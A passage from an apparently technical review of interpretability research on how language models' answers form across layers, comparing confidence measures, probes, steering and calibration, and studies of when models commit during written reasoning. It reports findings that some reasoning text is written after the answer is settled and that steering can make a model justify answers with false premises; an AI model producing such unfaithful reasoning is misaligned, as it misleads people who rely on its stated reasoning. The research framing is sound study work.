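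### When editing the state fails

TRACE chooses between readings of the hidden states without changing them. Changing the states is harder, even where researchers have located the error. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied sign errors in models' written mathematics. In one example, Qwen-2.5-72B did all the multiplication and addition for a determinant correctly but wrote a minus instead of a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83.

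Agarwal and colleagues replayed each solution up to the sign and used the logit lens to find the layer where the written sign had its largest lead over the other sign. Across five models and two tasks, this layer was in the last quarter of the network for 70% to 100% of the errors. They then subtracted a "minus" direction from the state at a few of the late layers that contributed most to the sign. If the error could be fixed where it arose, this should have turned wrong minus signs into plus signs and left correct minus signs unchanged.

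| Model | Determinants: wrong minus signs changed | Determinants: right minus signs broken | Integration by parts: wrong minus signs changed | Integration by parts: right minus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 39% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 34% | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Phi-4-14B | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 28% | 42% | 37% | 0% |

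The direction matters, because random directions of the same size changed only 1 of 923 signs. But on determinants, in the four models that responded, the intervention changed a larger share of the right minus signs than of the wrong ones. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the direction represents the minus sign itself, not the error. On integration, though, the intervention changed 13 of Qwen's 35 errors and none of its right signs. Right signs may sometimes be harder to change than wrong ones. If so, an intervention of the right strength would change only the wrong ones.

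Phi-4 had the most consistently late errors of the five models, yet the edit barely affected it. On determinants, the wrong sign had a median lead of 17.8, making it about 50 million times as probable as the right one. About 15 layers contributed to that lead. Agarwal and colleagues had predicted this failure before scoring the new cases. So knowing the layer where an error peaks was not enough to tell whether an edit there would work.

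They also tried transplanting activations at a single layer. Inserting the average activation from correct runs into wrong ones corrected almost no errors, while inserting the average from wrong runs into correct ones made 79 of 107 answers wrong in one test on Mistral. At some of these layers, the averages for right and wrong solutions were the same, so the average from correct runs contained nothing that could correct a wrong one.

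A similar problem arises when the signal is less specific than a sign. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong. Liu calls these failures "overthinking", referring to differences between repeated written answers, not between layers. A linear probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always choosing the more common kind.

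Liu tried 29 ways of adding fixed directions to the hidden states, and none reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The version aimed at each type of failure lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, and pushing every state along a direction shared by all the failures lowered it by 12.1 points. In three versions that Liu examined more closely, 38% to 56% of the answers changed, so the edits spoiled about as many correct answers as they fixed, or more.

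Removing the overthinking direction also lowered accuracy, by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference. Liu suggests that the direction overlaps with information the model needs to answer the question. Timing may be part of the problem too, because most of the signal appears only after the model has made its mistake. The probe worked at the end of the written answer, but at the end of the question it scored only 54.4%, against 50% for guessing.

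A small trained network that adjusted each state differently did slightly better, correcting 140 answers and breaking 104, for a net gain of 2.8 points. This suggests that fixed directions are part of the limitation, but the network still broke nearly three answers for every four it corrected.

Hidden states were more useful for deciding when not to answer. Liu used a probe for correctness to keep the 60% of answers that seemed most reliable. Accuracy on those was 72.3%, 5.5 points higher than on the full set. Taking the majority of ten sampled answers reached 72.7% without leaving any questions out, a gain of 7.4 points, but used ten times as much compute.

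## Do outcome categories tell more than continuous confidence?

Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs a signal that doesn't require knowing the correct one. A researcher can compute most confidence measures from the model's readings alone, but needs the true answer to sort programs into the four categories of Chen and colleagues (resolved, overprocessed, misresolved and unresolved). That extra requirement is justified only if the categories separate cases with similar confidence.

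### Five continuous measures

All five measures start from a probability for each possible answer at a given layer. The probabilities can come from a probe, CSD or a lens.

- The top probability is the probability of the leading answer.
- The margin is the gap between the two leading answers.
- The entropy, −Σ p ln p, ranges for ten digits from 0, when one digit has all the probability, to ln 10 (about 2.3), when all ten are equal. Dividing by ln 10 gives a scale from 0 to 1.
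- The rank is the position of one particular answer when all the answers are in order of probability.
- The divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, such as the probe's and CSD's at the same layer. Chen and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which takes the average of the two distributions, finds the KL divergence of each from that average, and averages the two results. It is 0 when the distributions match and ln 2 when they have no answer in common, so dividing by ln 2 again gives a scale from 0 to 1.

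The first three can contradict each other, as two invented readings show:

| Invented reading | Top digit | Second digit | Remaining digits | Margin | Entropy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 40% | 10% on one digit | 10 points | 0.41 |
| Y | 50% | 5.6% | 5.6% on each of eight | 44 points | 0.78 |

X and Y have the same top probability. Y is more confident by margin, but X is more confident by entropy because it assigns zero probability to seven digits. A claim about "confidence" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

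Unlike the other measures, rank requires choosing which answer to look up. You can check how the model's own output ranks at an earlier layer without an answer key, but you need one to find the rank of the correct answer.

### The case for categories, and against them

Models B and C from the first section both get the loop program wrong. Suppose each outputs its wrong digit with 90% probability and splits the rest evenly. Every measure of output confidence is then the same for both. But B is overprocessed, because it had a usable 5 and lost it. C never had one and is misresolved, meaning the readouts never agree on the right digit and the late CSD readings concentrate on one digit. If the categories describe what happened inside the models, restoring an earlier state might help B but probably not C.

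The usual objection to outcome categories is that binning a continuous score discards information. In the first version of the code study, a program with no joint-correct layer is misresolved if its late CSD confidence is at least 0.5 and unresolved otherwise. Confidences of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore get the same label, while 0.49 gets a different one. Similarly, a wrongly answered program counts as overprocessed whether the two readouts were both correct at a single layer by luck or agreed for fifteen layers.

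The outcome category is determined by all the readings, the true answer and the output, so it can't contain more information than they do. It can still be a better summary than a single confidence measure, because it draws on two readouts and the true answer. It is an open question how much of that advantage comes from using the true answer.

### A score that needs no answer key

Both versions of the code study include a score for identifying resolved programs without the true answer. It uses the last quarter of the layers, which in a 28-layer model means layers 21 to 27, and averages three quantities over them. With h for CSD's entropy and d for the divergence between the probe and CSD, both scaled from 0 to 1, and a for the share of layers where the two favour the same digit,

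score = (1 − h) · (1 − d) · a

Take models A and C. Suppose that in each of the last seven layers, both of A's readouts give 5 a probability of 90% and split the rest evenly among the other nine digits. In C, the probe does the same, but CSD gives the 90% to 4. CSD's entropy is 0.24 in both models, so entropy alone cannot tell them apart. The scores are:

- Model A: 0.76 × 1.00 × 1 = 0.76
- Model C: 0.76 × 0.18 × 0 = 0

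Because the three factors multiply, a model whose readouts never agree scores 0, however high the probabilities they give. But the readouts can agree on a wrong answer. If both had given 6 a probability of 90% from layer 21 on, as might happen in an overprocessed program, the score would still be 0.76. The score also depends indirectly on an answer key, because Chen and colleagues trained the probes on labelled programs from the same families.

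Across all models and families combined, the score separated resolved programs from the rest with an AUC of 0.850. In the first version, the AUC for individual models ranged from 0.764 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.901 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

Some of this success may come from telling easy program families from hard ones. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 71% of value-passing programs are resolved, compared with 25% of arithmetic programs. Ranking programs only by the share resolved in their family would give an AUC of 0.69. The score clearly does better than that, but AUCs within each family would show how well it works among programs of more similar difficulty.

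### Which part of the score does the work?

The first version reports how well single measures and larger sets of features identify resolved programs. The table gives results for 74,520 held-out records. For the last three rows, Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression on some combinations of model and program family and tested it on others.

| Predictor | Readouts needed | AUC, resolved against the rest |
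|---|---|---|
| CSD entropy | CSD | 0.803 |
| Probe entropy | Probe | 0.824 |
| Agreement | Both | 0.870 |
| The score | Both | 0.888 |
| Seven CSD features, fitted | CSD | 0.806 |
| Six probe features, fitted | Probe | 0.838 |
| All fifteen features, fitted | Both | 0.925 |

Agreement alone achieves nearly the same AUC as the product of all three factors, which is only 0.018 higher. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single readout also performs fairly well.

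The second readout matters more for telling all four categories apart. Balanced accuracy, the average share of cases identified correctly in each category, was 0.623 with both readouts, 0.406 with the probe alone, and 0.403 with CSD alone. Guessing would give 0.25.

Chen and colleagues explain this drop by saying that disagreement between the readouts defines the misresolved category. But under their own rule, a program is also misresolved if both readouts favour the same wrong digit in the late layers and have never agreed on the right one. Disagreement may simply be common in this category, because the probe often finds the right digit when CSD does not.

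They also tried to assign categories with fixed formulas instead of a fitted model, adding a fifth category for programs in which the probe never finds the answer. These formulas correctly identified 78% of resolved programs and 68% of unresolved ones, but only 42% of misresolved and 35% of overprocessed programs. A formula for telling overprocessed from unresolved programs had an AUC of 0.700. Someone would need this distinction to choose between undoing late changes and adding more computation, but without the answer key, the readings are a rather poor guide to it.

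That formula uses the total of the drops in CSD entropy from layer to layer. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues argue that this total adds nothing to the late readings, since it is roughly the early entropy minus the late entropy. That approximation holds only if entropy falls steadily. If it falls from 2.3 to 0.5 and then rises to 2.0, the net drop is 0.3 but the total of the drops is 1.8. An overwritten answer could produce this pattern. However, adding the total and a measure of late stability left the AUC for identifying resolved programs at 0.850.

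### Why the same score has two AUCs

In the first version, one table lists the score's AUC as 0.850 and another lists it as 0.888, both with a sample size of 372,600. A later passage links the 0.888 to the 74,520 held-out records, exactly a fifth of 372,600. The simplest explanation is that the second table has the wrong sample size and the score did better on the held-out records.

However, the category counts for the larger set are all multiples of five, so each distinct record may have been counted five times. Repeating every record equally would not change the AUC. The AUC of CSD entropy is also different, 0.720 for the larger set and 0.803 for the smaller one, so the discrepancy is not specific to the score. The two calculations probably used different programs or processed the readings differently.

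In the larger set, divergence alone had an AUC of 0.613, and measures of how entropy changes between layers had AUCs of 0.652 to 0.706. The revision still reports 0.850 for the score but gives no figures for the single readouts, so 0.850 is safer to cite.

### Why this is not a contest

These tests use continuous measures to predict the categories. A high AUC shows that the measures can partly reproduce the categories. A low AUC could mean that the categories contain information the measures miss, or noise, such as lucky joint successes. Neither result shows whether the categories or the measures are better at predicting anything else.

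The target is also very close to ordinary correctness, because a program counts as resolved only if the model's output is right. The two differ only for programs that the model answers correctly without a joint-correct layer, about 6% of those given to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. A detector of resolved programs is therefore mostly a detector of right outputs, and the obvious baseline for it is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The first version doesn't include that probability among its eight single measures. CSD's reading at the last layer comes closest, but it subtracts the model's preferences on the bare line, and the score averages it with readings from earlier layers.

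The outcome categories would predict correctness almost perfectly, but this would show nothing about the model, because resolved programs have correct outputs by definition and overprocessed programs have incorrect ones.

### Near misses and the runner-up

Rana's definition of a near miss avoids this circularity because it uses only the model's behaviour. A wrong answer is a near miss if, when the question is asked as multiple choice with the options in four different orders, the model picks the right option in at least three of them. Near misses made up 52% to 60% of wrong answers in the three larger models but only 6% in Llama-3.2-1B.

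The table shows how well three continuous measures separate near misses from real gaps in knowledge. The centroid rank orders the candidates by how close their centroids are to the hidden state at the layer where the answer first becomes readable. The output rank orders them by the model's final probabilities.

| Model | Centroid rank | Output rank | Confidence in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
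| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

Confidence is poor at identifying near misses because it describes only the answer the model gave. The right answer's centroid typically ranked first or second in near misses and fourth to eighth in gaps, but the probability of the wrong reply doesn't show this difference. The information is still present at the output, since the output rank is about as good as the centroid rank, and slightly better in three of the four models.

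The kind of question doesn't explain the result either. Among questions about countries, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.84 for the centroid rank and 0.36 to 0.74 for confidence.

These figures support the idea that two wrong answers given with equal confidence can differ in a meaningful way. They don't show that anyone could detect the difference in practice, because computing either rank requires knowing the right answer. The gap between the two nearest centroids doesn't require the right answer, and it might show that the model had a close second choice. Rana used this gap only together with two measures that do require the right answer, and the combination did about as well as the centroid rank alone.

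### Predicting correctness from many layers

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for continuous measures that need no answer key. They applied the logit lens to every layer of six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and recorded several measures, including entropy and the rank and probability of the token that the model eventually wrote. Rank and probability show how strongly each layer already supported the final output, so they are a continuous counterpart to the layer at which an answer settles. The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict from these measures whether an answer was right.

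On new questions, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.85 for trivia and 0.71 to 0.94 for MMLU. Asking the models how confident they were gave AUCs of 0.51 to 0.78 for trivia and 0.50 to 0.63 for MMLU. In every model, the layers before the last predicted correctness better than the last layer alone, but they also supplied many times more measures and included the second-to-last layer, which differs little from the last. On the trivia questions, the last layer's entropy and its probability for the output were still the most important individual measures.

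*LayerLens* (Rathi, 2026), a master's project at the University at Buffalo, reports a more direct advantage for trajectories. Rathi used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct next word through the 28 layers of Qwen3-0.6B. The trajectory score combines how steadily the rank improved, how early it entered the top 100 and how many layers it spent in the top 10. The score predicted whether the model's top token was correct with an AUC of 0.815, compared with 0.778 for the top token's final probability.

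This comparison favors the rank-based score over the top probability. The score is built from ranks of the correct word, and at the last layer that rank shows whether the prediction was right, so the score already contains part of the answer. Rathi also fitted the score's weights on the same corpus used to test it. Even with these advantages, the score did clearly worse than the top probability where that probability was between 40% and 60%, with an AUC of 0.601 against 0.837. Rathi recommends using the score alongside the top probability, not instead of it.

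The same project sorts trajectories into three types, which allows a rough check on what sorting costs:

| Trajectory type | Tokens | Correct word ranked first at some layer | Mean final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, early rise | 6,308 | 47.4% | 16.6% |
| Flat or erratic | 23,998 | 41.5% | 14.2% |
| Late rise | 6,017 | 27.8% | 3.5% |

Ranking tokens only by type would give an AUC of about 0.56 for predicting whether the correct word ever came first. The continuous score's AUC of 0.815 isn't strictly comparable, because it concerns the final prediction and excludes computer code. Still, sorting tokens into three types seems to discard much of the information in the full ranks. Rathi stresses that late risers were wrong 86.1% of the time under a more lenient standard of correctness, and argues that final confidence cannot detect them. But the last column shows that their final probability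 was already much lower than that of the other types, which suggests that final confidence can detect them.

A learned classifier can use the direction in which hidden states move as well as the scores they lead to. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained a small recurrent network to judge whether a proposed answer was correct, using the change in the hidden state at every layer and token. They trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on eight others. In Llama-3.1-8B, it beat a linear probe on a middle layer for all eight training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points on average. When trained on ARC-Challenge, for example, it reached 79.3% on the other datasets, compared with 70.5% for the probe.

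Simple measures of the path (its total length, its bends and the size of each step) predicted correctness on some datasets but not on others. The order of the steps seemed to matter, since a network that ignored it reached only 73.2% in the ARC-Challenge test.

It is less clear that changes in the hidden states matter more than the states themselves. When Damirchi and colleagues gave the recurrent network the states instead of the changes, it did better after training on ARC-Challenge (83.6%) but worse after training on OpenBookQA (69.9%, compared with 76.8% for the changes). The trajectory classifier also used every token and layer, while the probe used only one layer. The classifier beat the language model's average accuracy with examples in the prompt for only three of the eight training sets. These results favour using the whole trajectory over one layer, but the network's output does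 not show whether a wrong answer was overwritten or never formed.

### Confidence means different things at different layers

Halving every confidence would leave the AUC unchanged, because only the order matters. Calibration asks whether the numbers themselves are accurate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts n answers into bins by confidence:

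ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 54 right, and gives 40 answers with 70% confidence and gets 20 right. Its accuracy matches its confidence in the first bin and is 0.2 lower in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08.

Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026), in *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, measured ECE at every layer of three models that judged whether news articles were real or fake. With the logit lens, the answer appeared around layer 22 of 32. Confidence then rose above accuracy, and the last layers brought it back down. Singh and colleagues credit Joshi and colleagues (2025) with finding a similar late correction on multiple-choice questions. A confidence of 90% a few layers before the end can therefore be less reliable than the same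 confidence at the output. The code study's score averages over the last quarter of the network, where such a correction might occur.

The late correction also failed when the articles changed in style. On one set of original articles, LLaMA-3-8B was right 86.9% of the time, with an ECE of 0.016. Other researchers had used a language model to rewrite the articles, making fake news read like reputable reporting and real news like a tabloid. Across four such test sets, accuracy averaged about 49% and ECE about 0.34. On the worst set, accuracy was 37%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

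In a separate comparison, sensational and emotional rewrites hurt performance the most, while neutral ones had little effect. Singh and colleagues caution that such rewrites might hurt the model's performance on any task. A confidence measure that works on one set of inputs may fail on another, and so may categories predicted from the same readings.

*DiCal* (2026) uses information from a model's layers to recalibrate its continuous confidence, without sorting its answers into categories. It finds the layer where predictions diverge most, then uses the readings from later layers and a pretrained model's predictions to choose a temperature, a single number that divides all the output scores. Changing the temperature makes the model more or less confident but never changes its top answer.

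### When the shape guides a correction

A category could be a poor guide to correctness and still help to choose a correction. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked LLaMA 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases. They used the logit lens to follow the margin between "yes" and "no", and sorted the trajectories into three shapes:

- In the growing shape, an early and a late layer favour the same answer, and the margin grows substantially.
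- In the static shape, they favour the same answer, but the margin grows little.
- In the conflicting shape, they favour different answers.

Right and wrong predictions followed nearly the same curves for the growing and conflicting shapes. The curves separated only for the static shape, where the margin kept growing for right predictions but not for wrong ones.

Sakib and colleagues nevertheless used the shapes to adjust the model's answers. They reinforced the early preference when the margin grew, opposed an early "yes" when the margin stayed static, and left other answers unchanged. This corrected 17.7% of wrong predictions and spoiled 1.3% of right ones. Right predictions were far more common, so the method spoiled roughly one answer for every two it corrected. Choosing by shape did help, since applying the correction to every document raised the share of correct "yes" predictions that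 it spoiled from 0.1% to 6.4%. Shifting every answer by the same amount did more harm than good at every strength they tried.

Part of the benefit may come from the final margin alone. In most errors with a growing margin, the lens favoured the right answer but the model wrote something else, so using the final margin to choose the answer might fix some of them. The shapes are also bins of two continuous margins, separated by a cut-off, and the size of each correction depends on the early margin. A rule fitted directly to the two margins might do just as well.

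### A fairer test

None of these studies tests outcome categories and continuous measures on the same task with the same data. The programs from the code study would suit two such tasks.

The first is to predict whether the output is right. Here the categories must come from the readings alone, because the real ones already contain the result. A researcher could train the same kind of classifier on four sets of inputs:

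1. The output's top probability, margin and entropy.
2. The same measures from both readouts at every layer.
3. The predicted category.
4. The second and third sets together.

If the second set did no better than the first, reading the layers would have added nothing to ordinary confidence. The categories would be unnecessary if the fourth set did no better than the second. Since the predicted categories come from the same readings, any gain from them would mean that they summarise the readings in a form that is easier for the classifier to learn from. This is most likely with few training examples, so the comparison should cover several amounts of training data.

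The classifier should be tested on program families and models it has not seen, with all cut-offs fixed in advance. Computing AUC within each family would remove the advantage of recognising easy programs. Measuring calibration on rewritten programs, such as those with unrolled loops, would show whether the confidence values stay reliable when the form of the input changes.

The second task is to predict which wrong answers an intervention corrects. The true categories can be used here because they are defined without reference to the intervention, but the continuous measures should then use the true answer too. These measures could include the right digit's rank at each layer, its margin over the highest-scoring other digit, and the number of layers at which both readouts are right.

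The existing correction rates can't show whether the categories add information beyond confidence, because Chen and colleagues intervened differently on overprocessed and unresolved programs. A fair test would copy a state between the same two layers in every program and compare overprocessed and unresolved programs from the same family with similar output confidence. If one group were corrected more often, the category would add information that output confidence lacks. The category would still be unnecessary if the correct digit's margin at a middle layer predicted correction equally well.

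Such a test would also need more than the roughly 50 programs per family used in the earlier interventions. If the true correction rates were 45% and 30%, a researcher would need about 160 programs per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

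## Does the picture hold for longer answers and written-out reasoning?

The paired evidence comes from one narrow kind of question. Chen and colleagues tested open models with at most 14 billion parameters on short programs with one-digit answers, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. Many real answers are longer, and many models now reason in writing before answering.

Chen and colleagues also ran their models on CRUXEval-O, an outside benchmark in which a model predicts the output of Python code. Accuracy rose with size within each model family, and DeepSeek-Coder beat CodeLlama, which beat Llama-2. The ranking matches the one on their own programs, but they did not examine the models' layers on this benchmark, so the results don't test their account of how answers form.

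### Why a second digit is harder to read

In a pilot on 200 samples, Chen and colleagues tried two-digit answers. They give no success rates, but they note the basic problem that a wrong first digit interferes with reading the second.

Suppose the correct answer is 42. The model writes the 4 in one pass through its layers and the 2 in the next, with the 4 in its context. If it has instead worked out roughly 39, it writes a 3, and the natural next digit is 9. A reading of 9 is wrong, but it follows from the first error and isn't a separate mistake. A reading of 2 would match the answer key even though the full number would be 32.

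A researcher could insert the correct first digit, 4, before reading the second. But for programs that the model gets wrong, this gives the model a hint and puts it in a state it would not have reached by itself. Keeping only programs where the model gets the first digit right avoids the hint but leaves out the harder programs.

The two digits may also settle at different depths. Gupta and colleagues found that the first token of a multi-token fact needed the most layers, and Pal and colleagues found that one hidden state can contain information about the token after next. A full account of two-digit answers would therefore require reading both digits at both positions.

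### Layers and positions

In longer outputs, an answer can settle across layers at one position, or across positions as the text grows. Suppose a model writes the loop program's pairs (3,4), (4,4), (4,5), (5,5) and (5,6) before answering. Just before the third pair, the last layer should rank the start of that pair highest, because the model has to write it next. An ordinary lens reading there doesn't show whether the model already favours 5 as the final answer. To find out, researchers can train a probe to predict the final answer, or compare the probabilities of the possible answers at that point.

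Writing down an intermediate value also gives the model more layers in which to use it. If the value appears only at layer 25, few layers are left to use it. Once the model has written it down, the next pass can use it from the first layer on. Back-patching has a similar effect because it moves a late state to an earlier layer.

### When the preferred answer stops changing

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define commitment over a finite set of answers. For a yes-or-no question, they compute the following at each position t in the text:

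δ(t) = ln P(yes | text up to t) − ln P(no | text up to t)

Each P is the total probability that the model continues with one of a fixed list of phrasings of that answer. When δ is 2, "yes" has 88% of the probability that the two answers share. The model commits at the earliest position where δ is at least 2 in favour of the answer it eventually gives and the favoured answer never changes afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens from there to the position where a text-matching program can find the answer.

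This measure comes from the model's own probabilities, so it needs no trained probe. It also avoids the circular test of letting the model continue from different points in its own text. A model that always picks the most probable token would reproduce the same ending from any point, so the constant answer would not show early commitment.

However, δ does not measure how likely the model is to answer at that point. If "yes" has a probability of 0.08% and "no" 0.01%, δ is about 2.1, even though the model will almost certainly write something else next. CSD has a similar limitation because it compares only the digits.

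Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct judge whether the sum of four numbers is even. The model had to fill in five lines: the sum of the first two numbers, the sum of the other two, the total, "even" or "odd", and the verdict. They also reworded the prompt, changed the answer words to "affirmative" and "negative", and tried a task of judging whether one sum is larger than another.

| Task | Runs | Accuracy | Mean position of the answer | Mean lead, δ of at least 2 | Mean lead, δ of at least 8 |
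|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even or odd | 96 | 100% | 43.1 | 17.4 | 13.7 |
| Even or odd, reworded | 96 | 100% | 53.8 | 19.7 | 15.3 |
| Even or odd, other answer words | 96 | 100% | 41.3 | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| Comparing two sums | 64 | 84.4% | 36.6 | 31.1 | 20.8 |

The preference settled before the verdict in nearly every run. This lead was also positive in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. It was shorter but still positive in a stricter repeat where the text-matching program could find every answer.

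Part of the lead comes from the template. In the first task, the median lead was 10 tokens, and roughly ten tokens separate the end of the total from the verdict. So in about half of the runs, the preference settled only once the model had written the total. From then on, a reader could also work out the verdict. The line with "even" or "odd" gives the answer in other words, but the text-matching program doesn't count it.

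The comparison task is better evidence of early commitment. The preference settled about five tokens into the response, probably because a model can often judge which of two sums is larger without calculating either exactly. In eight runs, the model settled early on a wrong answer and then gave it.

The point at which a model commits to an answer during a run, like the layer at which it settles on one, can be identified only afterwards. In the first task, the favoured answer changed more than four times per run on average before the verdict appeared. Zhang and colleagues found that simple rules for detecting commitment during the run can stop too early, although calibrated rules can work in controlled settings.

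They also estimated δ from the hidden states, using a linear readout at layer 21 of 36. The estimates correlated with δ at 0.93 to 0.96 in the three even-or-odd tasks. When they left the reworded prompts out of training, the correlation on those prompts fell to 0.44, so the readout depended partly on the wording. Steering by adding a direction at layer 24 had little effect. At the highest strength, it shifted δ by 0.115 on average, compared with a typical margin of 2.58, and changed none of the final answers in a small test.

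### Answers readable before any reasoning

A model may favour an answer before it writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* with five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They took each model's states at the last token before the reasoning and built a probe from the difference between the average states for the two eventual answers. The table averages their results over the five models.

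| Task | Probe AUC, mean | Probe AUC, range | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 0.988–1.000 | 78.4% | 79.6% |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 0.993–0.998 | 85.8% | 85.6% |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 0.910 | 0.808–0.961 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 0.688–0.878 | 68.6% | 78.2% |

Cox and colleagues conclude that the probe works less well where reasoning is more useful. That fits the logic task, but reasoning raised accuracy almost as much on the sports task, where the probe still worked well. Perhaps the model favours an answer from the start on most sports questions, and reasoning corrects that answer in a minority of them.

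They also replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis in runs where the model had been right. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. A misleading argument had a much larger effect. On anachronisms, where the probe was almost perfect, the argument changed more than half of the answers in every model. So even when a probe can predict the model's answer before the reasoning, different reasoning can still change that answer.

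Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the hidden states while the model wrote, to test whether it affects the answer. This flipped answers more often than adding random directions of the same size, in every combination of model and task. Some of the altered reasoning was coherent but used false premises. In one example, the model called Lionel Messi a basketball player to justify the answer it had been steered towards. In other cases, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them.

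The experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the state before the reasoning had already fixed the answer. Cox and colleagues steered every token the model wrote, including the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have changed the answer directly. Steering only the last token before the reasoning would be a more direct test. They also tried one model trained to reason at length. Probes had some success on it, but steering had little.

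### Answers that appear only at the last step

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that answers emerge much later on tasks that need several dependent steps. They used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. For each layer, they trained a small nonlinear network to predict the final answer from the hidden state at any point in the reasoning.

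In one of their 12 tasks, the model had to say whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The readout's accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing, until the model had counted the last digit, then rose above 90%. Another task asked whether two points in a network are connected. There, the answer became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or loop. Without written reasoning, the models did little better than chance on both tasks.

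A probe can fail because it has the wrong functional form, even if the information is present. That explanation is less likely here because the probe was nonlinear and the same kind of probe succeeded once the model had finished counting.

On simpler tasks, such as questions about common knowledge, Xu and colleagues found a rough signal of the answer near the start, but it became reliable only near the end. They describe the early signal as pattern matching rather than a precise plan. Combined with other patterns in the reasoning, it still let Qwen3-32B skip written reasoning on up to 16.2% of questions with little loss of accuracy.

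### Text written after the answer has formed

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for reasoning that continues after the model has settled on an answer. They tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, logic and science questions.

Two checks were made after each step of the reasoning: whether the logit lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 30%, and whether the answer had already appeared in the text. The checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied widely between tasks, from 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on a general-knowledge benchmark to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning benchmark.

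Li and colleagues classified 58.0% of the 168,302 mismatches as "confabulated" steps, where the lens reading barely changed while the model kept writing. They interpret most of these as text written after the model had settled on an answer. But the reading can also be stable because it stays low. If a model mentions the correct option while listing the choices, the text check succeeds, but the lens reading may stay near zero because the next token is the start of another sentence. As the study describes the category, such a step would count as confabulated even if the model had not settled on an answer.

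The lens check also looks for the correct answer instead of the model's own choice, so it misses cases where the model commits early to a wrong answer. Only 1.4% of the mismatches fell into the category that requires the lens to detect the answer at least two steps before it appears in the text. That figure may understate early commitment if this category is counted once per response and the others once per step.

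A replacement test gives better evidence that some of the reasoning was unnecessary. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that met their definition of purely confabulated, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The final answer did not depend much on that text, regardless of when the model had formed the answer.

Li and colleagues also compared three readouts. The logit lens and Patchscopes, the self-decoding method behind CSD, agreed on about 75% of steps, both at middle depth and at the final layer. In nearly all the other steps, only Patchscopes detected the answer. They take this to mean that the logit lens tends to miss answers, in which case models may settle earlier than it shows. But Patchscopes may also finish some of the calculation itself.

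The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in the four combinations of model and benchmark that were checked. This is less impressive if on most steps neither lens detects an answer. The agreement rate on steps where at least one lens detected an answer would be more informative.

### Why the studies disagree about early commitment

Much of the disagreement arises because models can solve some tasks without writing out their reasoning, but not others. Models could judge anachronisms fairly well in a single pass, and probes could predict those answers before the reasoning began. When the task was counting digits, both the direct answers and the early readings were close to chance. Zhang and colleagues found the same contrast within their study. The model's preference settled early when it compared two sums, but usually much later when it had to decide whether a total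 was even.

The measures also differ. If the two answers are equally common and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, an AUC of 0.9 corresponds to about 82% accuracy, not 90%, and an AUC of 0.7, typical of the smaller models on logical deduction, corresponds to about 64%. Cox and colleagues could therefore report a readable answer where Zhang and colleagues, using their stricter definition, would find no commitment.

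One finding by Li and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the work of Cox and colleagues. The lens and the text tended to agree less where reasoning improved accuracy more. If low agreement meant early commitment, reasoning would help most when the model had already chosen its answer, but Cox and colleagues concluded the opposite. Low agreement can also mean that the lens failed to detect an answer the text had already given. Reasoning might also be both useful and partly unnecessary, as when a model needs ten steps to find the answer and then writes ten more.

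### What this means for the layer-by-layer account

These studies support parts of the account. Final answers were easiest to read between the middle and the last layer, at layers 20 to 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B and around layer 48 of 64 in Qwen3-32B. Stable readings could be wrong, and an answer could change after it became readable. Different readouts also disagreed about when the answer was present, as they do across layers within a single pass.

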